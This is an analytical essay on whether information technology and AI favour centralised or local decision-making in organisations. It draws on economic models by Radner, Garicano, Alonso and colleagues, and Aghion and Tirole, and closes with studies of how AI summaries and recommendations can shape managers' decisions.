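According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI favours centralisation through two channels. One is that it lets people record and transfer local knowledge. Software already reads old paper records into databases. Machine-learning systems can pick up an expert's habits from transcripts of her work, even if she could not explain them, and can find patterns, for instance in card fraud, that no person could list. Hayek's shopkeeper might have known that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, may now know this better from the company's till data.

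AI also lets one decision-maker handle more information. If headquarters can process information from only half of its sites, the λ required by the paper's condition doubles. AI may remove that processing limit.

In terms of the roofing example, the first channel makes the centre's information more complete and may also shorten the delay. But the same tools could carry knowledge outwards. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, managers can combine it with what they own, and decentralisation may become feasible where it was not. They still expect centralisation to prevail where λ is high and α is low. This is plausible for a network of warehouses, but less so for a group of restaurants with different menus.

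The early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and whether to call in extra staff. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. From 1987 Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, so headquarters could see each product's sales as they happened. Central managers, rather than store managers, decided what each store stocked and how much.

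These two cases fit the theory well because information improved first and local managers then lost decisions they used to make. A biscuit shop suits central control unusually well, because a few numbers about the time of day and customer flow capture most of what matters. The cases illustrate how the process can work, but two firms are too few to show how common it is.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of large firms. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the share of each industry held by its four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

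This evidence is weaker than it looks, because market share does not measure who makes decisions inside a firm. A chain of a thousand shops, for example, may let each manager choose her own stock. Market share can also rise for reasons that have little to do with information, such as mergers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they leave to future research the question of whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions.

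### Why local decisions may survive

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that could preserve local decision-making. They argue that people still read faces and voices better than machines do, and cope better with rare cases on which there is little data. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a disease that hardly appears in any training set. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves.

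Physical delay would remain even if machines made every decision. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to avoid rocks without waiting for instructions. Delays in financial trading are far shorter, but prices move so quickly that firms place their trading computers close to the exchange. Contracts between machines would still be incomplete, so a local system might need the right to act when something unforeseen happens.

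Law and preference also limit centralisation. Privacy rules may stop a firm from pooling its data, competition authorities may block a merger, and licensing rules may require a doctor or a pilot to take part in a decision. People may want a human judge to pass sentence however well a machine could do it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless expect centralisation to increase significantly, because they think decisions that have to stay local will make up a shrinking share of the economy. They add that the change may not be steady, since local decisions can be especially valuable in turbulent periods.

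The Great Recession gave economists a chance to test this last point. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) compared two predictions. On the "localist" view, a crisis favours firms that delegate, because conditions change quickly and local information becomes more valuable. On the "centralist" view, it favours centralised firms, because somebody has to make tough decisions, and a plant manager, for instance, is unlikely to propose closing her own plant.

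The researchers used one dataset on firms in ten OECD countries and another on business establishments in the United States. Both measured how much power headquarters had given to local plant managers before the recession. They identified the hardest-hit sectors by export growth and by the durability of their products, since customers can put off buying a new machine more easily than food. In those sectors, firms that had delegated more outperformed centralised ones. Results from two other measures of turbulence, the rate at which products came and went and the volatility of share prices, also supported the localist view.

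The timing rules out the possibility that firms delegated because they were already coping well with the crisis. Firms that delegate may still differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as having better plant managers. But if better managers helped equally in every sector, they would not explain an advantage in the sectors that suffered most. Aghion and colleagues also found that neither managers' fear of bankruptcy nor changes in coordination costs explained the result.

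Their finding is what the roofing example would predict if turbulence lowers persistence. With a one-day delay, reducing ρ from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the share the centre knows from 0.73 to 0.32, and the offices overtake it even though the reports are as fast and complete as before. Aghion and colleagues write that decentralisation seems to help the average firm in bad times, but will be worse than the alternative in many environments.

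### Efficient arrangements and actual ones

The roofing example and the café model show which arrangement gives the better result, but not which one an organisation will adopt. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the parties choose together who will own what before anyone invests. But a regional manager in the grants agency cannot buy her office, and head office can keep making decisions badly for years if nobody has the right to take those decisions away. A manager may also keep decisions that head office could make better, perhaps because she has friends in the local council.

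Centralising decisions may be hard to undo. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people have less incentive to invest in their own skills as they lose control over decisions. Regional staff who stop learning about roofers because nobody asks for their judgement will do worse than before if they ever get the decision back. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect large firms to gain political influence, through lobbying and because AI companies may shape what people read. They argue that whether this becomes a political problem depends less on centralisation itself than on how people hold the powerful to account.

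Head office may be able to control what the regional offices know. In the roofing example with a one-day delay, head office does worse than regional offices that read each other's reports, but better than offices that see only their own files. If head office runs the records system and gives regional managers access only to their own files, it makes itself the best decision-maker available. A consultant who compared the two remaining arrangements would then correctly recommend centralisation.

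## How much a single centre can process

Head office may have a complete, up-to-date file on every house and still be unable to decide what to do about them all. *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* (Radner, 1996) lists several costs of deciding, such as gathering, storing and sending information. A more serious limit, Radner adds, is that people do not know all the implications of what they know. A chess player sees every piece on the board but usually can't work out the best move. Radner thought that by 1996 it had become much cheaper to send and receive memos than to process them.

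### Too few responses

A centre can also fail because it has too few possible responses. According to W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances that need different responses.

Suppose houses become damp in six ways, and each needs a different remedy. If the grants committee can order only three of the remedies, it can fix at most three kinds of damp, however good its reports are. Ashby's law also sets a minimum for how much the outcome will vary. In the strictest case, no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With three responses, the same outcome can follow from at most three disturbances, so twelve disturbances lead to at least four different outcomes.

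A shortage of time can have the same effect as a shortage of remedies. If the committee has time to read only 100 files a week and pays a standard £2,000 on the other 2,900, those 2,900 houses all get the same response.

The committee could add responses by letting the regional managers choose the remedies, but it could also reduce the number of disturbances. It might announce that the agency now pays only for roofs, which three remedies may cover quite well. Householders with rising damp would then get nothing. This weakens Ashby's law as an argument for local decisions, because a centre with too few responses may simplify what it governs instead of sharing control.

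### Adding up a thousand reports

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it uses and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

The basic task is to add up numbers. In Cukrowski's *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (1995), each processor has a store of waiting items and a running total. In one step it reads an item and adds it to the total, and it can send that total to another processor instantly. The same model covers any task in which the grouping of the items doesn't affect the result, such as finding the best of many projects.

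One processor needs 1,000 steps to add 1,000 items. If 125 processors share them, each adds eight items in eight steps. The processors then combine their totals in pairs, which leaves 63 totals after one step, then 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Combining the totals takes seven steps, so the whole task takes 15.

Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the delay in Radner's fastest arrangement as

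N/P + log₂P

where N is the number of items and P the number of processors. The second term is the number of times P has to be halved to reach one. The formula is exact when P is a power of two that divides N. For the other numbers of processors below, which all divide 1,000, the logarithm has to be rounded up.

| Processors | Steps to add own items | Steps to combine totals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
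| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 125 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 250 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Adding processors cannot bring the delay below 11 steps, because the number of items that one total covers can at most double with each step after the first. Radner calls this the "iron law of delay". An organisation's delay grows without limit as the task grows, however many processors it has.

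The delay grows very slowly, though. With enough processors, a million items take 21 steps. That is no obstacle to running a very large organisation from one office if each step takes a second, but it means almost two years if each step is a monthly committee meeting. The law limits a centre only when the steps are slow compared with the changes it has to respond to.

A hierarchy's speed also depends on its shape. In Radner's fastest tree, every manager adds up some of the original items, and the top manager receives totals from people at every lower rank. AT&T called this "skip-level reporting", but Radner, whom Cukrowski quotes, did not think the practice was widespread.

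Suppose instead that 125 subordinates all report to one head, who only combines their totals. They finish in eight steps, but she then needs 125 more, for a total of 133. The fastest arrangement with a single head and one layer below her has about 32 subordinates and takes 63 steps. Adding more subordinates than that slows the organisation down. Removing the middle layers can therefore turn the head into a bottleneck unless she can process much more than before.

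Radner assumes that processors never make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner studied managers who compare projects two at a time and sometimes discard the better one. Suppose each comparison is right 95 per cent of the time and there are 1,024 projects in random order. By their formula, a single manager who keeps whichever project seems better after each comparison finds the best one less than 2 per cent of the time. A tree of 128 managers finds it 56 per cent of the time and takes 15 steps instead of 1,024.

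Most of the improvement comes from the order of the comparisons rather than from sharing the work. Schulte and Grüner's managers can remember only one project at a time, but a single manager with a notebook could run a knockout tournament, in which the best project has to survive only ten comparisons. She would find it about 60 per cent of the time, though she would still need roughly a thousand steps.

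### Dividing the work without dividing control

In Radner's model, all processors work at the same speed, so the only way to go faster is to add more of them. Cukrowski finds that dividing an organisation's fixed amount of labour and equipment among several processing centres can be worthwhile only if there are decreasing returns to scale, meaning that one large centre is less than twice as fast as a centre half its size.

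Ten machines that each do one step a second need 104 seconds to add 1,000 items. One machine ten times as fast needs only 100, because it has no totals to combine. Organisations that depend on people have to divide the work, because paying a clerk ten times as much does not make the clerk read ten times as fast. Computers have limits too, but a centre can gain far more speed by buying a faster machine than by paying a person more.

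A single centre can divide its work without dividing control. The agency's 500 hours of weekly assessment would fill about 14 full-time jobs. The committee could hire 14 clerks to apply its rules, or run many copies of an AI system that does so, and remain the only decision-maker.

Radner goes further, arguing that it would be inefficient for every decision in a large organisation to use all the available information, because processing is costly and slow. Since each decision-maker's capacity is also limited, he concludes that different people will inevitably make different decisions using different information. How far this is true depends on the decision. If the committee only needs the total cost of all the repairs, the tree of processors gives it the exact figure, but it can't work out 1,000 separate grants from that total.

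*Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) compares two ways for an organisation to repeatedly divide a resource, such as money, among shops whose needs keep changing. A central office can calculate every shop's share itself. Alternatively, each division can add up its shops' needs and report only the total, so that the centre never sees figures for individual shops. Each division then divides what the centre gives it among its shops.

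With 1,024 shops, the central office needs 14 periods to calculate the shares, where a period is the time one addition or multiplication takes. If the shops form 32 divisions of 32, each division needs nine periods for its own calculation. The centre needs another nine after it receives the divisions' totals, so its information is 18 periods old by the time it finishes.

If each shop's needs have a persistence of 0.95 per period, the delay formula from the roofing example implies that information 14 periods old explains 24 per cent of the variation in current needs. Information nine periods old explains 40 per cent, and information 18 periods old explains only 16 per cent. The divisions therefore have better information for their own decisions, but the centre has worse information for its broader ones. The arrangement needs only about 4 per cent more calculations in total.

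Faster processing reduces the divisions' advantage. If every calculation takes a tenth of the time, the single central office's information explains 87 per cent of the variation and a division's 91 per cent. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* similarly finds, in a related model, that the best hierarchies become smaller and more decentralised when the environment changes faster, and larger and more centralised when managers process information faster, for instance through better information technology. By this reasoning, AI would favour larger and more centralised organisations if it speeds up the centre's work more than it speeds up the events the centre must handle.

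### Common problems below, exceptions above

In Radner's model, managers differ in the information they have but not in what they know how to do. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains hierarchy by differences in knowledge. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to managers who have learned to solve rarer ones. This reduces training, because most workers never have to learn how to solve rare problems, and saves managers' time, because routine problems never reach them.

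Where a problem is solved depends on the cost of acquiring the knowledge to solve it and the cost of communicating it to someone who already has that knowledge. A simplified example with the grants agency shows how these costs work. Each regional officer handles 100 applications a month, which raise six kinds of problem, occurring 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 times. Head office can solve all six kinds. Passing a problem up costs £20, and keeping an officer trained in one kind costs £240 a month.

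Training an officer to handle a kind of problem is worthwhile if that problem occurs more than 12 times a month, since 12 referrals cost £240. The agency therefore trains its officers in the three most common kinds, and they refer the other 20 applications upward.

| | Cost per referral | Cost of training in one kind | Kinds officers solve | Applications passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £20 | £240 | 3 | 20 |
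| Cheaper communication | £8 | £240 | 1 | 60 |
| Cheaper knowledge | £20 | £100 | 5 | 4 |
| Both costs fall by three quarters | £5 | £60 | 3 | 20 |

When communication becomes easier, decisions move up the hierarchy, because it is no longer worth training officers to solve problems they could refer. Easier access to knowledge moves decisions down, because officers can solve problems that used to need an expert. A technology that makes both easier in the same proportion leaves decisions at the level where they were.

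The costs also affect how many officers one manager can support. If she can deal with 200 referrals a month, she can support ten officers at first and 50 when knowledge is cheaper. When communication is cheaper, each officer refers three times as many problems, but each problem takes less of her time. If her time per referral falls in proportion to the cost of communication, she can support only about eight officers.

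### A test with factories

Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) tested these predictions in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, using data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. To measure a plant manager's autonomy, they asked how much she could invest without headquarters' approval and how much say she had over hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

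They treated two technologies as ways of making knowledge easier to acquire. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gives plant managers data such as stock and orders, and computer-aided design and manufacturing helps production workers solve technical problems. They treated internal data networks as a way of making communication easier.

Information technology and internal networks had opposite effects on autonomy. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP, and production workers had more in firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal networks. Better information technology also went with more people reporting to each plant manager.

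A firm that already trusted its plant managers might have been more willing to buy software for them, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore also used two differences that firms had not chosen, their distance from where ERP originated and telecommunication costs that varied with national regulation. This strengthened the results. Distance is an imperfect solution because firms near where ERP originated may be unusual in other ways.

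The ERP result fits poorly with the claim that better information concentrates control. Software that shows a plant manager her stock can usually also show it to headquarters, as Walmart's satellite network did, yet these plant managers ended up with more autonomy. On Garicano's theory, the effect depends on whether a system mainly helps people solve problems themselves or refer them to someone else.

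*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) cites the 2014 study as evidence that information technology decentralises decisions. That is only half of the study's result, and the other half may matter as much for AI.

### What AI makes cheaper

AI can lower both of Garicano's costs. An assistant that tells a regional officer how to deal with an unusual lease makes knowledge easier to acquire, and a system that condenses her file into three lines for head office makes communication easier. AI can also solve the problem itself, which the planning software and networks in the 2014 study generally did not do. This increases the number of cases a centre can handle, and so resembles the second channel in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument.

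There is good field evidence that AI can pass knowledge down a hierarchy. *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-service agents who received an AI assistant. According to Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart*, the agents became 15 per cent more productive on average, and the least experienced 34 per cent more. Deloitte attributes this partly to the assistant's suggestions, which often replaced senior agents' informal advice. Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often, as Garicano's theory would predict if agents could solve more problems themselves.

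The study does not establish that the agents gained control. An agent who may ignore the assistant's suggestions has more knowledge and as much freedom as before. But if her employer penalises her whenever she ignores one, the people who choose and configure the assistant have gained control over her work, even though she solves more problems and refers fewer to others. In Garicano's theory, whoever solves a problem also decides the answer. With an AI assistant, the agent may deal with the customer while someone else has already decided the answer.

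Two theoretical papers from 2026 set out what AI may do to hierarchies, and neither tests its predictions on organisations. Banerjee and Singh ask when an organisation would lower its costs, after allowing for risk, by giving a task to an AI system instead of a person. They assume that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people. From this they conclude that hierarchies become flatter, with more subordinates per manager, and they derive conditions under which middle managers are especially easy to replace. They stress that their results describe the cheapest arrangement under these assumptions and do not predict what firms will do.

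Banerjee and Singh also write that AI may process large volumes of routine information better than people but fail on unfamiliar exceptions, so the right number of levels depends on which exceptions an organisation meets. They describe a related model by Xu and colleagues (2025), which gives different results depending on whether AI works at the level of the workers or of the experts. As AI improves, the number of subordinates per manager may rise at some stages and fall at others.

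Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, focus more on who decides. They describe three phases. Organisations first automate routine tasks and leave decisions where they are. They then pool their data and move decisions to higher levels, which reduces employees' autonomy. In the third phase, some organisations settle into "sustained centralization", in which senior managers control the AI. Others use AI to return decisions to local staff, often after retraining them.

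This is a useful reminder that early centralisation need not last, but it is hard to test as a prediction. Shirangi and Pittinsky allow an organisation to take either path, combine them or move back and forth between them, depending on its culture, industry, competitors and choices, so almost any outcome in the third phase would fit. The third phase may also be less open than they suggest, because the senior managers who would have to give decisions back are the ones who gained them through centralisation in the second phase.

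### Fewer layers and who decides

Deloitte argues that many layers of management exist to gather information, interpret it and pass it on, and that AI can now do much of this work. In its illustrative example, a technology company uses AI to close its monthly accounts. Under the old process, an accountant, an analyst and a manager pass the work between them five times and take six to eight working days. Under the new one, a single "narrative owner" prepares the report with AI and passes it once to the manager for review, and the job takes three to four days. The time the manager spends compiling the report falls from about two days to less than half a day.

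These figures come from a consultancy's example, not measurements of a real company, so they are weak evidence of how much time AI saves. The example is more useful for showing how autonomy and control can grow together. The narrative owner does work that two people used to share, which gives her more say over the report. But formal approval thresholds and an audit trail replace informal checks, so the manager can also see more exactly what she did. Deloitte adds that organisations that remove layers without preparing their managers tend to recreate those layers through unofficial approvals. These approvals would not appear on an organisation chart either.

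Suppose the grants agency abolishes its ten regional managers, so that 50 inspectors report directly to the committee and each handles 60 of the 3,000 weekly applications. Decisions could then be made in two ways. In the first, inspectors decide 95% of applications themselves and pass the other 150 to the committee, which spends 25 hours a week on them. In the second, inspectors photograph the damp and an AI system sets every grant by the committee's rules. The organisation chart is the same in both cases, but inspectors make most of the decisions in the first and none in the second.

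Without AI, the committee could have chosen the second version only by finding 500 hours a week or hiring staff. A superior with 50 subordinates had to leave most decisions to them, so a flat hierarchy was reasonable evidence of local autonomy. Once a machine can assess every case, the same flat hierarchy may instead mean that the centre directs people without any managers in between.

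## When subordinates or AI tools filter what the centre hears

A committee with a machine that can assess every case still depends on what people put in the files, and those people usually have interests of their own. A regional manager wants money for her region, and an inspector may want to hide that he approved a ceiling that later collapsed. The earlier calculations allowed for late and incomplete reports but assumed they were honest. When people have a stake in the outcome, what they report depends on what they expect the centre to do with it.

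### Why both managers exaggerate

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a firm with two divisions, each run by a manager who alone knows its conditions. A division loses profit when its decision does not suit those conditions and when the two divisions' decisions differ. Each manager cares more about her own division than about the other, while headquarters cares about both equally. Either the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or they write to each other and each makes her own. In both cases their messages are *cheap talk*, meaning they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them.

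The roofing example fits this model if each region bears half the cost of the gap between the two rates. Suppose again that δ is 3 and the first region's best rate rises to £240, but each manager now cares only about her own region. The first manager expects the second region's best rate to be the usual £200. If she reports the truth and head office believes her, it will set rates of £223 and £217, as before. £223 is too low for her, because head office also considers the second region's losses. She would do best to claim that her region's best rate is £264, so that head office sets rates of £237 and £227.

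Head office knows this, so it will not take a claim of £264 at face value. Alonso and colleagues show that a manager in this position can credibly report only a range that contains her best rate. The ranges are narrow near the usual rate, where she has little reason to exaggerate, and wider at rates further from it.

If the gap between the rates matters more, head office sets the two rates closer together and responds less to news from one region. With δ at 10, the manager would want to claim £273. Because she has more reason to exaggerate, her reports become vaguer.

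When the offices decide for themselves, the first manager writes to the second instead. She would like the second office to pay £240 too, which would close the gap with no loss to her. But the second manager puts her own region first, so she would pay £240 only if she believed that the first region needed £307. If the gap matters more, the second manager follows the first office's rate more closely for her own sake. With δ at 10, a claim of £288 would be enough to get her to pay £240. The first manager therefore has less reason to exaggerate, and her messages become more precise.

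Let b be the proportion by which a manager would like to exaggerate. For example, b is 0.6 if she wants to make £40 above the usual rate look like £64 above it. If all rates within some range are equally likely, her message in the most informative outcome possible leaves out b/(3+4b) of the variation in her region's conditions. The message's completeness is the share of that variation it conveys, or 1 − b/(3+4b).

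| δ | Claim she would like head office to believe | Completeness | Claim she would like the other office to believe | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £253 | 92% | £360 | 80% |
| 3 | £264 | 89% | £307 | 83% |
| 10 | £273 | 87% | £288 | 85% |
| 100 | £279 | 86% | £281 | 86% |

Head office always hears more from a manager than the other office does, because its aims are closer to the manager's. But this advantage almost disappears when coordination is very important.

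### When the offices still do better

Each office knows its own conditions exactly, whereas head office has only the offices' reports. But head office weights both regions equally and knows both rates, since it sets them. The next table compares the average losses on the earlier scale, where the loss is 100 if neither office reacts. The less biased managers give the other region two thirds of the weight they give their own.

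| δ | Managers care only about their own region: head office decides | Offices decide | Less biased managers: head office decides | Offices decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 35.1 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

If coordination matters little, the regional offices do better than the centre however selfish their managers are. If it matters greatly, they still do better as long as the managers are not too biased towards their own regions. When δ, the importance of coordination, is 3, the offices do better if each manager values a pound of the other region's losses at about 56p or more of her own. Above about 65p (11/17 of a pound), they do better at any finite δ. Alonso and colleagues conclude that a great need for coordination is not in itself a reason to centralise.

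The offices' advantage is small, though, and at a δ of 10 it does not show in the rounded figures. Head office's advantage when managers are selfish is several times larger. When managers nearly share their aims, the model is therefore better evidence that centralisation gains little than that decentralisation gains much.

The result also depends on the two divisions being alike and deciding at the same time. If one decides first, or if they differ in size or in their need for coordination, head office does better once coordination matters enough. The divisions can still do better than head office if their managers' bias is small and they are not too unequal in size.

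In the model, head office cannot commit in advance to a rule for using the reports. If it could, it would do at least as well as the offices. Its only aim is the two divisions' profits, so the model does not cover a head office that wants more control for its own sake.

Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of their predictions, but they describe two companies that fit them. Before 1918, General Motors paid its division managers a share of their own division's profits, whatever the corporation earned. It later set up committees in which the divisions exchanged information, and a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the corporation's profit. Alfred Sloan, its president, thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work. In the 1990s, BP's exploration division made similar changes after splitting into almost 50 business units,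 whose leaders at first focused mainly on their own results. Because the changes succeeded at both companies, these cases don't show how often such changes fail.

### What subordinates stop learning

In the roofing example, the managers learn their local conditions without effort. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who has to make an effort to learn anything. He and his superior each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. If she is informed, she chooses the project. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

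The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1−E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.6, he decides in 48 per cent of cases. If E rises to 0.9 and e stays at 0.6, he decides in only 6 per cent. The superior has the formal right to decide in both cases, so better information alone has given her effective control.

But his probability is unlikely to stay at 0.6, because what he learns makes a difference only when she has learned nothing. In the model he increases his effort until

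(1−E)b = g′(e)

where b is now what his favourite project is worth to him and g′(e) is the cost to him of a slightly better chance of being informed. Suppose that this cost is proportional to e, and that e is 0.6 when E is 0.2. Then e is always 0.75(1−E). Suppose also that his favourite project is worth 80 to the superior on average and her own favourite 100. The table leaves out what it costs her to get information.

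| Superior informed | Subordinate informed | He decides | Neither is informed | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 60 |
| 20% | 60% | 48% | 32% | 58 |
| 50% | 38% | 19% | 31% | 65 |
| 90% | 8% | 1% | 9% | 91 |

With these numbers, a superior who is informed a fifth of the time does slightly worse than one who is never informed, because the loss from discouraging her subordinate outweighs the gain from what she learns. She has to be informed more than a third of the time to gain anything. At 90 per cent she gains a great deal, but she also comes to depend on her own source. If it fails, her subordinate has only an 8 per cent chance of knowing what to do, down from 60 per cent.

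The subordinate may also withhold information that would help his superior investigate. If she becomes informed, he gets only part of the benefit his favourite project would have brought him. If that share is 50 per cent and his own chance of being informed is 60 per cent, he does better by staying silent. If the share is 80 per cent, he does better by telling her. In the basic model, a subordinate with the formal right to decide has no such reason for silence, because she cannot overrule him. Taking that right away can therefore deprive the superior of information she needs to make good decisions.

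One remedy is for the superior to be too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole find that she does best with more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because overload makes her promise to leave them alone believable. An AI system that reads every file would remove the overload and, with it, this encouragement for subordinates to learn.

### Fear and the dictator's dilemma

A superior who can punish people gives them a further reason to hide things. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the result the *dictator's dilemma*. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, so he becomes less sure of their support as his power over them grows. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012) gives the example of Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests as emperor. He could learn little about his playing from the judges, because he had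 the power to execute them. Wintrobe (2001) infers that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in power.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that repression also has the opposite effect, because a ruler with a large security force can mobilise it more easily. In their model, a popular ruler always sees public support, while an unpopular one is more likely to see it when repression is higher. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised. If people openly show their discontent, he mobilises and survives.

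Suppose that the ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. When the public appears to support him, he and the opposition both estimate the chance that he really is popular as

0.4/(0.4 + 0.6q)

With little repression and a q of 0.1, the estimated chance that the ruler is popular is 87 per cent. An opposition that challenges him only if it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that he is unpopular therefore does not act. With a q of 0.5, the estimate falls to 57 per cent and the opposition challenges him. If mobilising still takes a lot of resources, the ruler gambles that his support is real and does not mobilise, and he loses power in 30 per cent of all cases. With a q of 0.9, he can hardly tell whether he is popular, but if mobilising now takes few resources, he does it every time and survives.

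In this example the ruler is least secure when repression is moderate, so greater power makes him less secure only up to a point. A harsh enough ruler can survive without knowing what people think, but he needs to know it to govern well. A head office that everyone fears might keep its authority, but it would still need honest reports to find out which houses are damp.

Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate the gamble with Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's Communist leader. In August 1968 tens of thousands of people cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square. In late 1989 he spoke there again, and the crowd, which party officials had hastily assembled, jeered him. Video of the event shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

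Systematic evidence of what subordinates hide is rare, because researchers seldom see both the original information and the report. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) compares internal messages that a monitoring agency in China sent to higher officials with complaints that citizens had posted publicly online. The agency systematically concealed complaints of corruption when they implicated lower-level officials. According to Stanford News (2018), accusations of misconduct such as embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach higher officials than complaints about pollution or education policy.

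Whether officials held a complaint back depended on whom it implicated. Pan and Chen considered whether the complaints had seemed unreliable or unimportant, but that would explain this pattern poorly. The case also differs from the dictator's dilemma because these citizens were willing to complain in public, and the information disappeared only when it reached officials whose colleagues it could harm. Messages from one agency cannot establish how common this is, but they show that a centre can set up a channel to learn about its own officials and still miss what it most needs to know.

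### Measuring without a reporter

A head office that distrusts its managers may try to do without their reports. It could take roofers' rates directly from their invoices, for example, or put moisture sensors in the walls of damp houses, so that it doesn't rely on a manager who may want to favour a region or protect a career.

This can shift the balance towards the centre. In the roofing example with selfish managers and a δ of 3, head office's loss falls from 49 to 43 if it can observe conditions in both regions perfectly. If the regional offices receive the same data but still decide for themselves, their loss falls from 53 to 47. It stays above head office's because each office puts its own region first. Perfect information made the two arrangements equally good when everyone shared the same aims, but it leaves head office with an advantage when aims conflict.

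A sensor records only what somebody chose to measure, and people can manipulate its readings. For example, a householder who wants a grant can raise a humidity reading by hanging wet washing beside the sensor.

### The summary as a filter

Nobody on the committee can read the output of thousands of sensors, so an AI system will probably summarise it, rank the cases and recommend what to do. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign the decisions. The system is then in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's informed subordinate. This can happen even if the system has no goals of its own. Its recommendations will still reflect choices people made when they trained it and wrote its instructions.

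A summary can mislead even if nobody intends it to. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term *qualification attrition* for the loss of important assumptions, doubts or dissent as an analysis passes from one stage to the next. Suppose an inspector writes that a new roof will cure the damp provided the neighbour repairs his gutter. The AI summary says a new roof will probably cure the damp, and the manager's briefing recommends a new roof. The committee approves it, and the house stays damp. Each person may have done a reasonable job, but the committee never learned that the cure depended on the gutter.

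Hill distinguishes this filtering from shortening, since a forty-page report can bury the condition about the gutter that a one-line summary could keep. Adding advisers may not help, because several AI systems may use the same data or repeat the same framing.

Hill offers a plausible theory but no data. Human assistants also drop caveats, and the theory does not establish whether AI systems drop more of them. Hill claims only that AI can increase the speed and volume of such summaries and make it easier to produce explanations that look complete.

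Park uses theory and data to examine whether an organisation can change what an AI system recommends. The vendor trains the system, the organisation writes its instructions, and the user asks it questions. Park's theory is that instructions and questions can change recommendations only within limits set by the vendor's training.

To test this, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing or halt and find the source. One option in each dilemma matched the values that vendors train into their models, which here meant halting. Park asked for each recommendation 50 times, first neutrally and then after adding pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. A reversal meant that a model favoured the option matching those values at least half the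 time when asked neutrally, but less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the vendor's kind of option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Comparing the two Llama versions is most informative, because they share an architecture and differ only in their later training. That training clearly changed the defaults, but it is less clear that it removed useful flexibility. In the ten dilemmas where the version without it leaned towards the vendor's kind of option, that version chose the option only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a small shift was enough to reverse its preference. A model that chose at random would also look flexible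 by this measure. Some rigidity is also desirable, since a good adviser might still want to halt the food factory after hearing that shareholders were impatient.

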